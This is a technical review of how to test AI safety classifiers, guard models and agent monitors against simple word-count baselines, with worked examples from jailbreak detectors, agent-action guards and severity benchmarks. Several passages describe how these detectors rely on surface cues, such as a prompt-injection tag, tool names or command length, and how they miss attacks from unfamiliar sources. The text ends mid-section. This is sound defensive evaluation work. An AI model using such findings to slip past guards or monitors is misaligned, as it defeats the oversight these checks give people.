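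Word features fail when a writer misspells a word. "Proccess" and "process" are different words, but they share four of the five character 3-grams in "process" (pro, roc, ces and ess). Character n-grams also link related forms such as "threat" and "threaten", but they match accidental fragments too, such as "kill" in "skill". *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) found that sequences of three to five characters worked best in its TF-IDF baseline for ranking comments by toxicity. In Majhi and colleagues' tests, word and character models were almost equal on ordinary jailbreak prompts, with F1 of 0.964 and 0.959. On deliberately misspelled versions, the word model fell to 0.910 and the character model only to 0.933.

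Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in harmful and in harmless text, then multiplies the ratios as if the words occurred independently. Suppose "ice" and "cream" always occur together and each is twice as common in harmless text as in harmful text. The pair is then also twice as common, but Naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios and gets four. This double counting often makes its scores too extreme, though they can still rank texts well. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with Naive Bayes on word 1- to 3-grams and reports Naive Bayes accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00. Naive Bayes is fast and needs little tuning, but a fair comparison shouldn't rely on it alone.

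### The likelihood ratio of two n-gram models

An n-gram language model estimates the probability of each word from the words just before it. To build a harm detector, a researcher trains one such model on harmful text and another on harmless text, then compares the probabilities they give to a new text. With word pairs, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}{P_{\text{harmless}}(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}$$

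A positive total means that the text is more typical of the harmful collection. With invented probabilities, "Kill the process" works out as follows:

| Word | Word before it | Probability, harmful model | Probability, harmless model | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | (start of text) | 0.004 | 0.001 | +2 |
| the | kill | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 |
| process | the | 0.0005 | 0.004 | −3 |

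The total is −2 bits, so the sentence is four times as probable under the harmless model as under the harmful one, although a keyword list containing "kill" would have flagged it. If one text in five is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 4 before reading the sentence and 1 to 16 afterwards, which is a probability of about 6%.

A word pair that never occurs in one of the collections would otherwise get a probability of zero and an infinite ratio, so n-gram models use smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen sequences. Long texts also accumulate large totals, so dividing by the number of words makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

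Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) used half of this method in *Perplexed by Quality* to filter adult and harmful pages out of web text used to train language models. Earlier filters had trained an n-gram model on clean text such as Wikipedia and removed pages with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely words at each step. Jansen and colleagues instead trained a model on 23,702 harmful documents and flagged pages with perplexity below 13.51. On their test set, this reached 99% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless documents.

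The filter did much worse on new web pages. It flagged all 28 pages already labelled harmful in a file that had contributed to the training data, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had not. These counts assume that the paper's table swaps its two columns of errors, as its text and reported flag rate of about 1% suggest. The filter also flagged roughly 1,200 unlabelled pages in each file. Some of these may have been harmful, but the paper doesn't report how many.

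The test set probably made the task too easy. Its harmful documents came from a web crawl and its harmless ones from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles, so a model could do well by recognising web pages. A fast word-based classifier that Jansen and colleagues trained on a similar mixture flagged 65% of a sample of ordinary web text, as you would expect if it had learned to recognise web pages. A perplexity below 13.51 is also very low for an n-gram model on new text, which suggests that test documents repeated passages from the training documents.

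A single model also gives low perplexity to a page full of common phrases, whether or not the page is harmful. The ratio of two models' perplexities is the better baseline because much of this general predictability cancels out.

### Length and formatting

A strong baseline should also include simple measures of the text's form. Majhi and colleagues add eight to their n-grams: length in characters, number of words, average word length, the shares of punctuation, capitals, digits and special characters, and how much the words repeat. If harmful prompts in a benchmark are long role-play scenarios and harmless ones are short questions, length alone may predict the label. If the baseline omits length, information that comes from length would then be wrongly attributed to the classifier's score.

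It helps to report the baseline with and without these facts. The difference tells a reader how much of the benchmark depends on form.

### Keeping related texts together

Researchers usually test a baseline by cross-validation. They divide the texts into, say, five folds, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every text has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

Random folds don't test the baseline fairly when texts are related. If a benchmark inserts 100 different requests into one jailbreak template, random folds put about 80 of the resulting texts in the training data and 20 in the test data. The baseline can then recognise the template's wording without having learned anything about harm. All texts from one template therefore belong in the same fold, and so do all turns of one conversation, because they share names and topics.

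The jailbreak dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has up to a million examples but only 261 wrapper templates, or up to about 3,800 examples per template. Wu and Wei use each template equally often around harmful requests and closely worded harmless ones, so its words can't predict the label. Most benchmarks lack this balance and need grouped folds.

Like a shared template, a shared source dataset can reveal a prompt's label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets, 11 of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts. Any feature that identifies one of those 11 also reveals the label, and a separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The main probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The probes used a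 language model's activations, but a word-counting model could also learn the style of each source.

Grouping by dataset is a harder test than grouping by template, because the held-out data contain new topics as well as new wording. A baseline that fails this test may have learned the style of its training datasets, or it may not have seen the new vocabulary in training.

### Who gets to train on the benchmark

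In many comparisons, the baseline is trained on the benchmark's own data, while the safety classifier is used as released. This favours the baseline, which can learn the benchmark's topics and its annotators' rules, such as whether swearing alone counts as harmful, while the classifier applies its developer's policy. Even if the baseline scores higher, the classifier may still be better at judging meaning.

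Training the baseline only on other datasets can overcorrect. When Majhi and colleagues tested on jailbreak sources absent from training, every TF-IDF model had an F1 below 0.43. F1 was also a poor measure there, because 97% of the test prompts were malicious and a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.985.

A better remedy is to give the classifier the same labels by fitting a small regression from its score to the benchmark's labels, within the same folds. This corrects the score's threshold and scale. A nested regression, which adds the score to a baseline that already includes the words, does this automatically. But refitting can't correct a ranking that follows a different policy from the benchmark's, so a baseline trained on another dataset is still worth reporting alongside the one trained on the benchmark.

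The two models should also receive the same text. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, the TF-IDF model used whole documents, while the neural models used only the first 512 tokens. In a safety test with the same mismatch, the baseline would receive a harmful request at the end of a long prompt, but the classifier would not.

### How many labels the baseline gets

A word-counting model needs many examples, because it has to meet a word before it can learn a weight for it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measured this for a TF-IDF model on single words and 2-grams. The table gives its AUROC:

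| Training labels | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.842 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.934 | 0.614 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.967 | 0.710 |
| all available | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.845 |

The number of harmful examples matters more than the total number of labels. The full toxicity set has about 5,082 labels, but only about 7.5% of those texts are toxic, so 500 labels include roughly 38 toxic examples and the full set about 383.

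Lee and Kondor compared this baseline with a probe trained on one language model and transferred to a second without any labels on the second. For toxicity, the transferred probe reached 0.952. They note that it beats the TF-IDF model with 500 labels by a wide margin, but this comparison unfairly favours the probe. The original probe needed labelled texts, and a TF-IDF model can use those labels directly because it doesn't depend on any language model's activations. The fair comparison is with the baseline that uses all the labels, which reached 0.904. On jailbreaking, that baseline scored higher than the probe, at 0.98 compared with 0.93.

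Lee and Kondor also made the toxicity test harder for word counts. When they removed every test text that contained one of the baseline's 50 most predictive words, the baseline's score fell to 0.751 and the probe's rose slightly, to 0.969. Some of the baseline's drop is expected, because they used its own weights to choose which texts to remove, but the probe didn't need those 50 words. In a second test, where toxic and non-toxic texts had similar vocabulary, the baseline scored 0.706 and the probe's score also fell, to 0.852. They couldn't run the first test for jailbreaking because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words.

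Classifiers learn at different speeds, so which one performs better can depend on the number of labels. Wu and Wei found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to their best performance on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model. A curve over several label counts is therefore more informative than a comparison at one.

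### What adding up words can't represent

Even with unlimited labels, a model that adds one weight per word has limits. Consider two questions, "Is it safe to drive after four beers?" and "Is it dangerous to drive after four beers?", with the possible replies "Yes" and "No". The harmful exchanges are "safe" with "Yes" and "dangerous" with "No". Let s, d, y and n be the weights of "safe", "dangerous", "Yes" and "No", let c be the sum for the words that the questions share, and let t be the threshold. To flag both harmful exchanges, the model needs

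$$c + s + y > t \quad\text{and}\quad c + d + n > t$$

To pass both harmless ones, it needs

$$c + s + n < t \quad\text{and}\quad c + d + y < t$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives 2c + s + d + y + n > 2t, and adding the second gives 2c + s + d + y + n < 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights satisfies all four inequalities. The harm depends on the request and reply together.

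Lee and Kondor tested a similar interaction on 2,000 exchanges. They counted a chatbot's reply as an error if it complied with a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. Separate probes detected harmful prompts and refusals almost perfectly. A weighted sum of the two probe scores predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.906, and a model that could also multiply the scores reached 0.974. The weighted sum probably did so well because the four combinations of prompt and reply weren't equally common. On artificial data with the same structure, a linear probe stayed at chance.

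Negation creates the same problem. "Good" and "not bad" are positive while "bad" and "not good" are negative, and one weight for "not" can't reverse the effect of both adjectives. A 2-gram model can learn "not bad" as a unit, but "not at all bad" is too long for a 2-gram to cover.

Because single-word counts ignore order, they can't distinguish "I will call the police if you hurt her" from "I will hurt her if you call the police", although only the second is a threat of violence. A 2-gram model could tell them apart by the pairs "you hurt" and "will hurt", but only if it had learned useful weights for them.

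Shuffling the words of each text tests whether a safety classifier uses their order. A single-word model gives the shuffled text the same score as the original. If the classifier's AUROC stays nearly the same over several random shuffles, word order contributes little to its ranking on that benchmark. The classifier may ignore order, or the benchmark may contain few texts like the two about the police.

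A fall in performance on shuffled text is hard to interpret, because the classifier may have lost the meaning or may react badly to garbled text of any kind. One check is to retrain its last layer on shuffled texts and measure how much performance returns. Another is to shuffle whole sentences, or blocks of several words, which leaves most of the local grammar intact. Strong performance on shuffled text isn't conclusive either, since a capable language model may reconstruct the original order of a short sentence, as people can.

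### A procedure for testing a new classifier

1. Remove duplicate texts, and record each remaining text's template, conversation and source. *Baszta* reports that 213 of the 4,495 different texts in its calibration data also occurred in the training data, and its check covered only exact matches.
2. Assign whole groups to folds, and use the same folds for every model.
3. Train TF-IDF models on word 1–2-grams and on character 3–5-grams, and compute the likelihood ratio of two n-gram models. Add length and formatting. Choose all settings within the training folds, and combine the features if that helps there.
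4. Repeat the training with randomly permuted labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, ran this control on its probes and got 10.6% accuracy where chance was 10%. A result far above chance would point to an error in the set-up.
5. Run the safety classifier on the same full texts. Compare the baseline with a model that has both the baseline's output and the classifier's score, and report the gain along with the partial correlation.
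6. Put a confidence interval around the gain with a paired bootstrap. Draw groups at random with replacement until the sample has as many groups as the original test set, compute the gain on that sample, and do this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
7. Repeat the comparison with fewer labels, with whole sources held out and with shuffled words.

The bootstrap in step 6 has to draw whole groups because 100 copies of one template carry much less independent evidence than 100 unrelated prompts, so drawing single texts would make the interval too narrow. It also has to be paired, with both models scored on the same sample, because some samples are easier for both models. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts, so training the models several times on different subsets gives a useful second estimate of uncertainty.

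*Baszta* shows how much these precautions can change a result. Its classifier first appeared to beat a rival Polish model, with an average F1 of 0.699 to 0.619 across five harm categories, but only the new classifier's thresholds had been tuned for that benchmark. When both were tuned the same way, the rival scored higher, 0.782 to 0.712, though the interval for the difference ran from 0.263 in the rival's favour to 0.046 in the new classifier's. With 520 texts and only four harmful examples in one category, the benchmark was too small to show which system was better.

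## How well word counts alone predict safety labels and verdicts

A word-counting model can predict the harm label well on many public safety datasets. Wu and Wei found this while looking for data to study safety probes. They gathered 26 datasets, including ToxicChat, Civil Comments and BeaverTails, and trained a TF-IDF model on the single words and 2-grams in each, keeping related texts in the same fold. On the 14 of the 26 datasets that gave complete results, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

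Wu and Wei conclude that words alone separate the labels in all 14 datasets. That is a fair description of the datasets with the highest AUROCs, but at an AUROC of 0.70 the model ranks the harmful text below the harmless one in three out of ten pairs.

When word counts alone predict the labels very well, there is little room to measure what a classifier adds. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, which makes 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. A word-count model with an AUROC of 0.98 ranks 9,800 of them correctly, so even a perfect classifier could improve on only 200. If the word-count model ranked just two harmful texts below every harmless one, those two texts would account for all 200 errors and for the classifier's entire measured advantage.

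Wu and Wei also trained a probe on the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on the same 14 datasets. With the largest number of labels they used for each dataset, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.898 on every dataset. Where the word model reached only 0.70, the probe was better by about 0.2, so its score carries a good deal of information there that the word model lacks. The gap is approximate because the word model's result comes from cross-validation and the probe's from a separate test set.

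On seven of the 14 datasets, the probe reached 0.90 or more with only 32 labelled texts. Qwen2.5-7B may have already learned a concept of harm that a few examples were enough to locate, or the probe may have relied on a few telltale words. A forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, illustrates the second possibility with OLMo, a language model with published training checkpoints. Probes separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher even at the earliest checkpoints, when the network was still close to random and had learned almost nothing about language. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can pick some of them out. The everyday instructions came from a separate dataset, Alpaca, so these words may have indicated a prompt's source as much as its harmfulness.

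### The Polish classifier on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Baszta* compares its fine-tuned language model with two word-counting models, first on validation data similar to the training data and then on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts. The training data is mostly statements, whereas the Gadzi Język prompts are jailbreak-style commands to a chatbot. Macro-F1 in the table is the average F1 over five harm categories. Micro-F1 pools the decisions from all five, so common categories count for more.

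| Model | Validation, macro-F1 | Gadzi Język, macro-F1 | Gadzi Język, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on TF-IDF | 0.717 | 0.393 | 0.690 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.868 | 0.462 | 0.642 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.911 | 0.496 | 0.778 |

Logistic regression comes within about four points of the language model on both macro-F1 measures. Part of its success on the validation data may come from how the developers built the dataset. They took many examples from existing corpora that cover only hate speech, and made 200 self-harm prompts by combining items from fixed lists of verbs, targets and contexts. A word-counting model can easily recognise such prompts if similar ones occur in the validation data.

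More surprisingly, the language model lost about as much macro-F1 on Gadzi Język (0.415) as logistic regression did (0.406). If the language model had learned the meaning of harm and logistic regression only the vocabulary associated with it, logistic regression should have lost more when the wording changed.

However, all three models used thresholds from other data, which can lower F1 even when the ranking is good. *Baszta* reports that the language model still ranked the new prompts well but gave harmful ones much lower probabilities than before. When the developers rescaled its scores and chose new thresholds on a third of Gadzi Język, its macro-F1 on the rest was 0.699. They report no such adjustment for the word-counting models. The choice of threshold changed the language model's result by about 0.2, six times the gap between it and logistic regression. Comparing the two models' AUROCs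 would have been better.

A gap of 0.034 is also small given that the developers' test split has only four vulgar prompts. Detecting three of them instead of two, with no false alarms, raises the F1 for that category from 0.67 to 0.86 and the macro-F1 by 0.038, more than the gap itself.

The micro-F1 column is even less informative, because 97% of the prompts are labelled "crime". According to *Baszta*, a program that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 on the test split. All three models in the table score lower.

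### Cheap jailbreak detectors against larger models

Majhi and colleagues trained their word-based detectors and their larger models on the same prompts, so neither type had an advantage in labels. They pooled nine public sources into 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious, and split these at random. The larger models included Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned.

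The best word-based detector came within one percentage point of Gemma-2B in F1. It used LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, on TF-IDF features and simple measures of form such as length. Decision trees can learn that a word matters only in combination with another, whereas logistic regression just adds up word weights. A simpler linear model on word features still reached an F1 of 0.964, so combinations of words can't have mattered much.

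There is direct evidence that Mamba-130M, one of the larger models, worked differently from the word-based detectors. It is a neural network that processes words in order, and its F1 of 0.960 was almost the same as the linear model's. But Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the two models' errors overlapped. Each model was wrong on roughly 4% of the prompts, so independent errors would have overlapped by only a few per cent, and some prompts were evidently hard for both. Still, on most of the prompts that one model got wrong, the other was right, which would be unlikely if Mamba-130M had learned the same word weights.

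The word-based detectors did badly on new sources. Majhi and colleagues report that the detectors confidently labeled 72% of the attacks in this test "benign". Since new words add nothing to the score, a prompt full of them can score close to an ordinary harmless prompt.

Majhi and colleagues used the graded score from a word-based detector to decide which prompts were uncertain enough to send to a second model, Mamba-130M. On prompts from new sources, the system sent 20% to Mamba-130M, which raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. It did not send most of the attacks, because the detector had scored them as harmless with high confidence.

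The test on new sources changed the type of prompt as well as the vocabulary. The training sources contain many long jailbreak prompts, with role-play and invented rules, while several of the new ones, such as AdvBench and StrongREJECT, consist mainly of plain harmful requests. A detector that had learned to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones could be expected to let a short, plain request through. Its failure shows that the words that identify jailbreak prompts don't identify plain harmful requests, but not that the vocabulary of harmful requests differs too much between sources for a word-based detector to learn.

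### Detectors that see only the chatbot's answer

Word counts can also predict whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) gave several small language models requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks sorted by topic. They sampled up to five answers to each request and trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features to recognise successful jailbreaks.

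The detector's performance depended on which model's answers it judged. A detector trained on answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an AUROC of 0.95 on answers from the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 0.52, about chance, on answers from Gemma, a model from another developer. One trained on answers from distilgpt2, an older and weaker model, reached 0.82 on Gemma's answers. Luo and Gowda suggest that related models use similar phrases and that weaker models produce more explicit harmful text. The differences are also partly due to chance, because Gemma gave so few harmful answers that a few examples could change the result considerably.

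Luo and Gowda compared results across topics and found that the detector relied on both signs of harmful behaviour and topic-specific words. Topic words are a poor guide to what an answer does, because a refusal to help with phishing or a warning about it may also contain the word "phishing".

The labels are a further problem because they came from simple automatic rules. One rule checked whether the model had declined, and another checked for text that was harmful or resembled instructions. If numbered steps and imperative verbs satisfy the second rule, a TF-IDF model can predict the label by recognising instructions, even harmless ones such as a bread recipe. A high AUROC would then show that word counts can reproduce a simple text rule. Similarly, with labels from a guard model, the baseline could be predicting the guard's verdicts rather than harm.

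### A three-level audit

A cue can predict a label, correlate with a classifier's verdicts, or influence those verdicts, and these are three separate properties. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested them in turn in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*. They studied guards for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or running commands. The guard checks each action before the agent takes it and allows or blocks it.

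At the first level, the audit uses a deliberately simple rule that sees only the suspected cue and measures how well this rule predicts the labels. At the second, it measures how much more often the guard blocks actions when the cue is present:

$$\Delta_{\text{assoc}} = \mathbb{E}[g(x) \mid a = 1] - \mathbb{E}[g(x) \mid a = 0]$$

Here g(x) is 1 if the guard blocks action x and 0 if the guard allows it, and a is 1 if the cue is present. Researchers can compare only actions with the same label, so that the guard's verdicts don't appear to depend on the cue merely because harmful actions contain it more often.

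At the third level, they edit the cue and leave everything else alone. Some guards can give different verdicts on identical input, so the audit compares probabilities of blocking over repeated calls:

$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\Pr[g(T(x_i)) = 1] - \Pr[g(x_i) = 1]\Big\}$$

T is the edit, and n is the number of actions. The audit also includes a placebo edit that changes only the spacing of the input. If the placebo changed the verdicts as much as the real edit, the cue itself would probably not be the cause.

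#### Cues that predict the labels

Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied LinuxArena, a collection of records of agents working on computer systems, some honestly and some while carrying out an attack. They found that the average length of an agent's commands predicted which records were attacks with an AUROC of 0.910, and that attacks tended to have shorter commands. A TF-IDF model on character sequences reached 0.934. When trained on nine of the ten computer environments and tested on the remaining one, it scored between 0.90 and 1.00 every time.

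A second dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, contains 1,220 actions from tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A program that gave each action the most common label for its tool had an F1 of 0.901. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested it on a domain absent from its training data, its F1 fell to 0.495 because few of the tools occur in more than one domain.

A third, AgentHarm-Traj, shows that F1 can be misleading even without a cue. Of its 731 actions, 525 are unsafe, so a program that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.836. The harmful tasks are also longer, with about seven actions each compared with fewer than two for the harmless ones. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every task equal weight, the F1 of the guard model TS-Guard fell from 0.902 to 0.719. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe actions, rose slightly, from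 0.754 to 0.776. The guard separated the two classes about as well as before, and its F1 fell because unsafe examples made up a smaller share of the total.

#### Graded scores when the cue stays the same

LinuxArena includes graded suspicion scores from a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took the highest score in each record and compared records whose commands were of similar length. Within these groups, the monitor's scores had an AUROC of 0.896, against 0.607 for command length, so the scores reflect more than length.

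This control is weak, however, like the control for simple features in Tayebi Arasteh's medical study. Both a TF-IDF model and the number of actions in a record predicted the labels better than length did. In the records with monitor scores, the number of actions had an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.905 for length, but the comparison didn't hold the number of actions constant. That number may even have affected the result, because the comparison used the highest score in each record, and a record with more actions has more chances of a high score. People also produced the attacks in this sample, whereas Claude Opus produced the honest records, so the monitor may have responded partly to differences in style.

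The other comparison holds the action constant. In AgentHarm-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of actions with the same tool and arguments but different labels, depending on the task. TS-Guard's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.922 where the action was unsafe and 0.413 where it was safe. The unsafe average was higher in 11 groups and equal in the other five. A word model that saw only the action would have given both versions the same score. TS-Guard must therefore have used the surrounding context, though it could have been reacting to alarming words in the user's request.

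#### Cues that change the verdict

For the remaining two levels, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose a tag that AgentDojo's attack templates put around the injected text. The tag appears in the history of all 352 unsafe actions in AgentDojo-Traj, but also in that of 321 of the 868 safe ones. They compared how often seven guards blocked safe actions that had the tag in their history and safe actions that did not. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model that they instructed to act as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe actions with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The difference was about 10 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and under four for TS-Guard.

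A gap of 74 points looks like strong evidence that Haiku follows the tag. But the tagged actions also come from histories that contain an attack, and a cautious guard might block them for that reason alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore selected 32 safe and 32 unsafe actions with the tag and edited them in several ways. In one version, they replaced the tag with another that described the enclosed text as untrusted external content. In another, they gave the tools meaningless names but kept the descriptions of what the tools do. Haiku judged every version three times. It blocked all the unsafe actions every time, so the edits affected only its false alarms. Their reported accuracies imply these rates for the safe actions:

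| Version of the safe actions | Share that Haiku blocked |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Placebo (spacing only) | 50% |
| New tag | 36% |
| Meaningless tool names | 76% |
| Both edits | 48% |

The tag's wording and the tool names each affected Haiku's verdicts more than the placebo did. GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate over all 64 actions didn't change with the new tag and rose by only one point with the new tool names. A compressed version of TS-Guard changed its verdict on three of the 64 actions with the new tag.

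The new tag lowered Haiku's false alarms by 17 points, far less than the 74-point difference between tagged and untagged actions. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the edit replaced the tag instead of removing it. Removing the tag might have had a larger effect, or the attack in the history might account for most of the 74-point difference.

It is also unclear whether Haiku was wrong to react. The new tag makes the source of the text clearer to a guard, and a tool with a meaningless name may deserve more suspicion. No human judges checked whether the edited actions were equivalent to the originals. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these particular edits. They chose Haiku because it had the largest gap of the seven guards, so its result is weak evidence of how common such sensitivity is. Luna's underlying score may have changed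 even though its verdicts did not, since a score can move without crossing the threshold.

### What a high baseline can prove

If word counts predict a benchmark's labels almost perfectly, a high score on it can't show that a classifier responds to the meaning of the texts. This is why Wu and Wei built their own datasets from minimal pairs.

But such a score doesn't show that the classifier counts words either. In some of the studies above, that conclusion would have been wrong or at least too strong. Mamba-130M matched a word-based detector in F1 but made mostly different errors. Luna blocked tagged actions more often than untagged ones, but editing the tag didn't change its verdicts.

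High word-count baselines give some reason to suspect that a classifier trained on the same data learned little beyond vocabulary, since learning more would improve its training score only slightly. In *Baszta*'s training data, for example, a model could have achieved most of the final validation score using vocabulary alone. The suspicion is weaker for a large language model that learned from a great deal of other text before its safety training, and for a guard that never trained on the benchmark.

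### Harmful texts do use different words

Words are often legitimate evidence of harm, so a high baseline may not be a defect. Someone who asks how to make a weapon will usually name it. A word-counting model should therefore do well on a dataset of real messages, and a dataset whose harmful and harmless messages did not differ in wording would misrepresent what people write. Demirkiran and Ernstberger make a similar point about their tag, which marks text as coming from outside and so carries information that a guard should use.

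A baseline that has learned the vocabulary of harm should also work on harmful texts from other sources. The results are mixed. The TF-IDF model for LinuxArena worked in every new environment, but all ten environments came from one project, and the attacks there may share a style for reasons unrelated to harm. The jailbreak detectors and the lookup of tool names failed on new data. The Polish baseline lost about half of its macro-F1, but so did the language model, which suggests that the change of test set and thresholds caused much of the loss. These baselines probably learned both the vocabulary of harm and patterns specific to how researchers had collected the texts, in proportions that seem to vary a good deal between datasets.

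Even where words are genuine evidence of harm, they may not be enough for a working filter. Suppose that 2% of a million messages are harmful, and that a word-counting model detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 18,000 harmful messages and flag 49,000 harmless ones, so almost three out of four flags would be false alarms. Many of those 49,000 would presumably be messages in which an alarming word has a harmless meaning. A safety classifier that cleared most of them without missing more of the harmful ones would be considerably better.

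## Whether the grades track severity better than words do

Moderators who can read only 100 of 1,000 flagged messages need to know which are the worst. They could use a graded harm score to find them if the score rises with severity among harmful texts. A high AUROC doesn't show that it does, because AUROC only measures how well the score ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to every harmful text and 0.1 to every harmless one. Its AUROC is 1, although it scores a crude insult and a credible death threat the same. Rank correlation can also mislead if the test includes harmless texts. If half of the texts are harmless and the rest are spread evenly over four levels of severity, this classifier's scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with severity. All of that correlation comes from separating harmful texts from harmless ones. A test of severity should therefore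 compare harmful texts with each other.

Training on yes-or-no labels gives a classifier little reason to order them. Such training usually minimizes the log loss. If a share q of the texts of some kind have the label "harmful" and the classifier gives them all the score s, the average loss is

$$-q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

The expected loss is lowest when a text's score equals the probability that annotators label it harmful. If they label all crude insults and all death threats harmful, the ideal score is 1 for both. Severity affects the ideal score only where milder texts get mixed labels, so the score should rise near the policy's border and then flatten. A real classifier may still score severe texts higher because they contain more signs of harm. But a word-counting model could do the same, since three threatening words add more weight than one.

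### Guard models on texts with severity levels

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models directly against severity. It uses a scale for each of 11 harmful topics, with level 0 for safe responses and levels 1 to 4 for harmful ones. The levels depend on seven dimensions, such as whether a response discusses, instructs or endorses, and whether it affects individuals or whole groups. For invasion of privacy, a general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and ready-to-use instructions are level 4. Experts assigned levels to the 988 test examples.

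The probability the guard models assigned to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with severity, and all the models were overconfident on the less severe responses. Yin and colleagues conclude that a guard model needs to predict severity levels explicitly. They trained their own model to do this on about 52,000 examples with yes-or-no labels and 2,600 with severity levels.

A weak correlation with severity doesn't mean the scores track words instead. Responses at different severity levels can share the same topic vocabulary, so a list of trigger words might not rank them well either. Other surface features, such as length and the number of imperative verbs, could rank them well because both tend to be higher in detailed instructions than in general discussion.

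A lexical baseline such as TF-IDF could also predict the severity labels in Yin and colleagues' training data by learning the styles of the language models that generated the responses. They fine-tuned a separate model for each severity level, and each label records which model generated the response. The expert labels in the test set are better evidence, but language models generated those responses too.

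Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *FlexGuard* whether a guard model can adapt to stricter and looser policies by moving its threshold. Their benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs in five tiers (benign, low, moderate, high and extreme). The strict policy allows only benign texts, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows the benign, low and moderate tiers. For guard models that give a probability of "unsafe", Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy on validation data. A model whose scores put the tiers in the right order should need only a new threshold to adapt to each policy.

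Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. BingoGuard's largest drop was 15.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 received each policy's rules as instructions, and its F1 dropped by over 8%.

These drops overstate the problem, because F1 depends on how many texts count as unsafe. Half of FlexBench is benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so one can calculate how two invented classifiers would do:

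| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that count as unsafe | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| F1 of a classifier with 90% detection and 10% false alarms throughout | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| F1 of a classifier that identifies benign texts perfectly but can't order the rest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The classifier that is equally good under every policy still loses 9% of its F1, and the one with no information about severity loses 33%. Qwen3Guard loses 19.2%, so its scores probably contain some information about severity, but not enough to order the tiers reliably. An AUROC for each boundary would have given a clearer answer.

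A language model also helped produce FlexBench's severity labels. It proposed each label with a written reason, and human annotators checked and corrected it. The model's labels matched the annotators' on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, but these figures may be higher because the annotators saw the model's reasons first. If guard models tend to label text as that model does, the labels could favour them over a lexical baseline.

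Ding and colleagues then trained a guard model, FlexGuard, to give a severity score from 0 to 100. A language model with a scoring rubric supplied the target scores, which they adjusted to fit existing yes-or-no labels. During the last stage of training, the guard model's reward for a score was

$$2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{E_{\max}}$$

where r is the target, r̂ is the model's score and E_max is the largest error possible for that target. If the target is 80, a score of 80 earns 2 points and a score of 60 earns 1. A yes-or-no label would treat both scores as correct. Ding and colleagues report that FlexGuard was more accurate than existing guard models and more stable across policies. How much of its score a word-counting model could reproduce is a separate question that these results don't answer.

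### What calibration can and can't fix

A badly calibrated score gives the wrong probability of harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They sorted each model's verdicts into M bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

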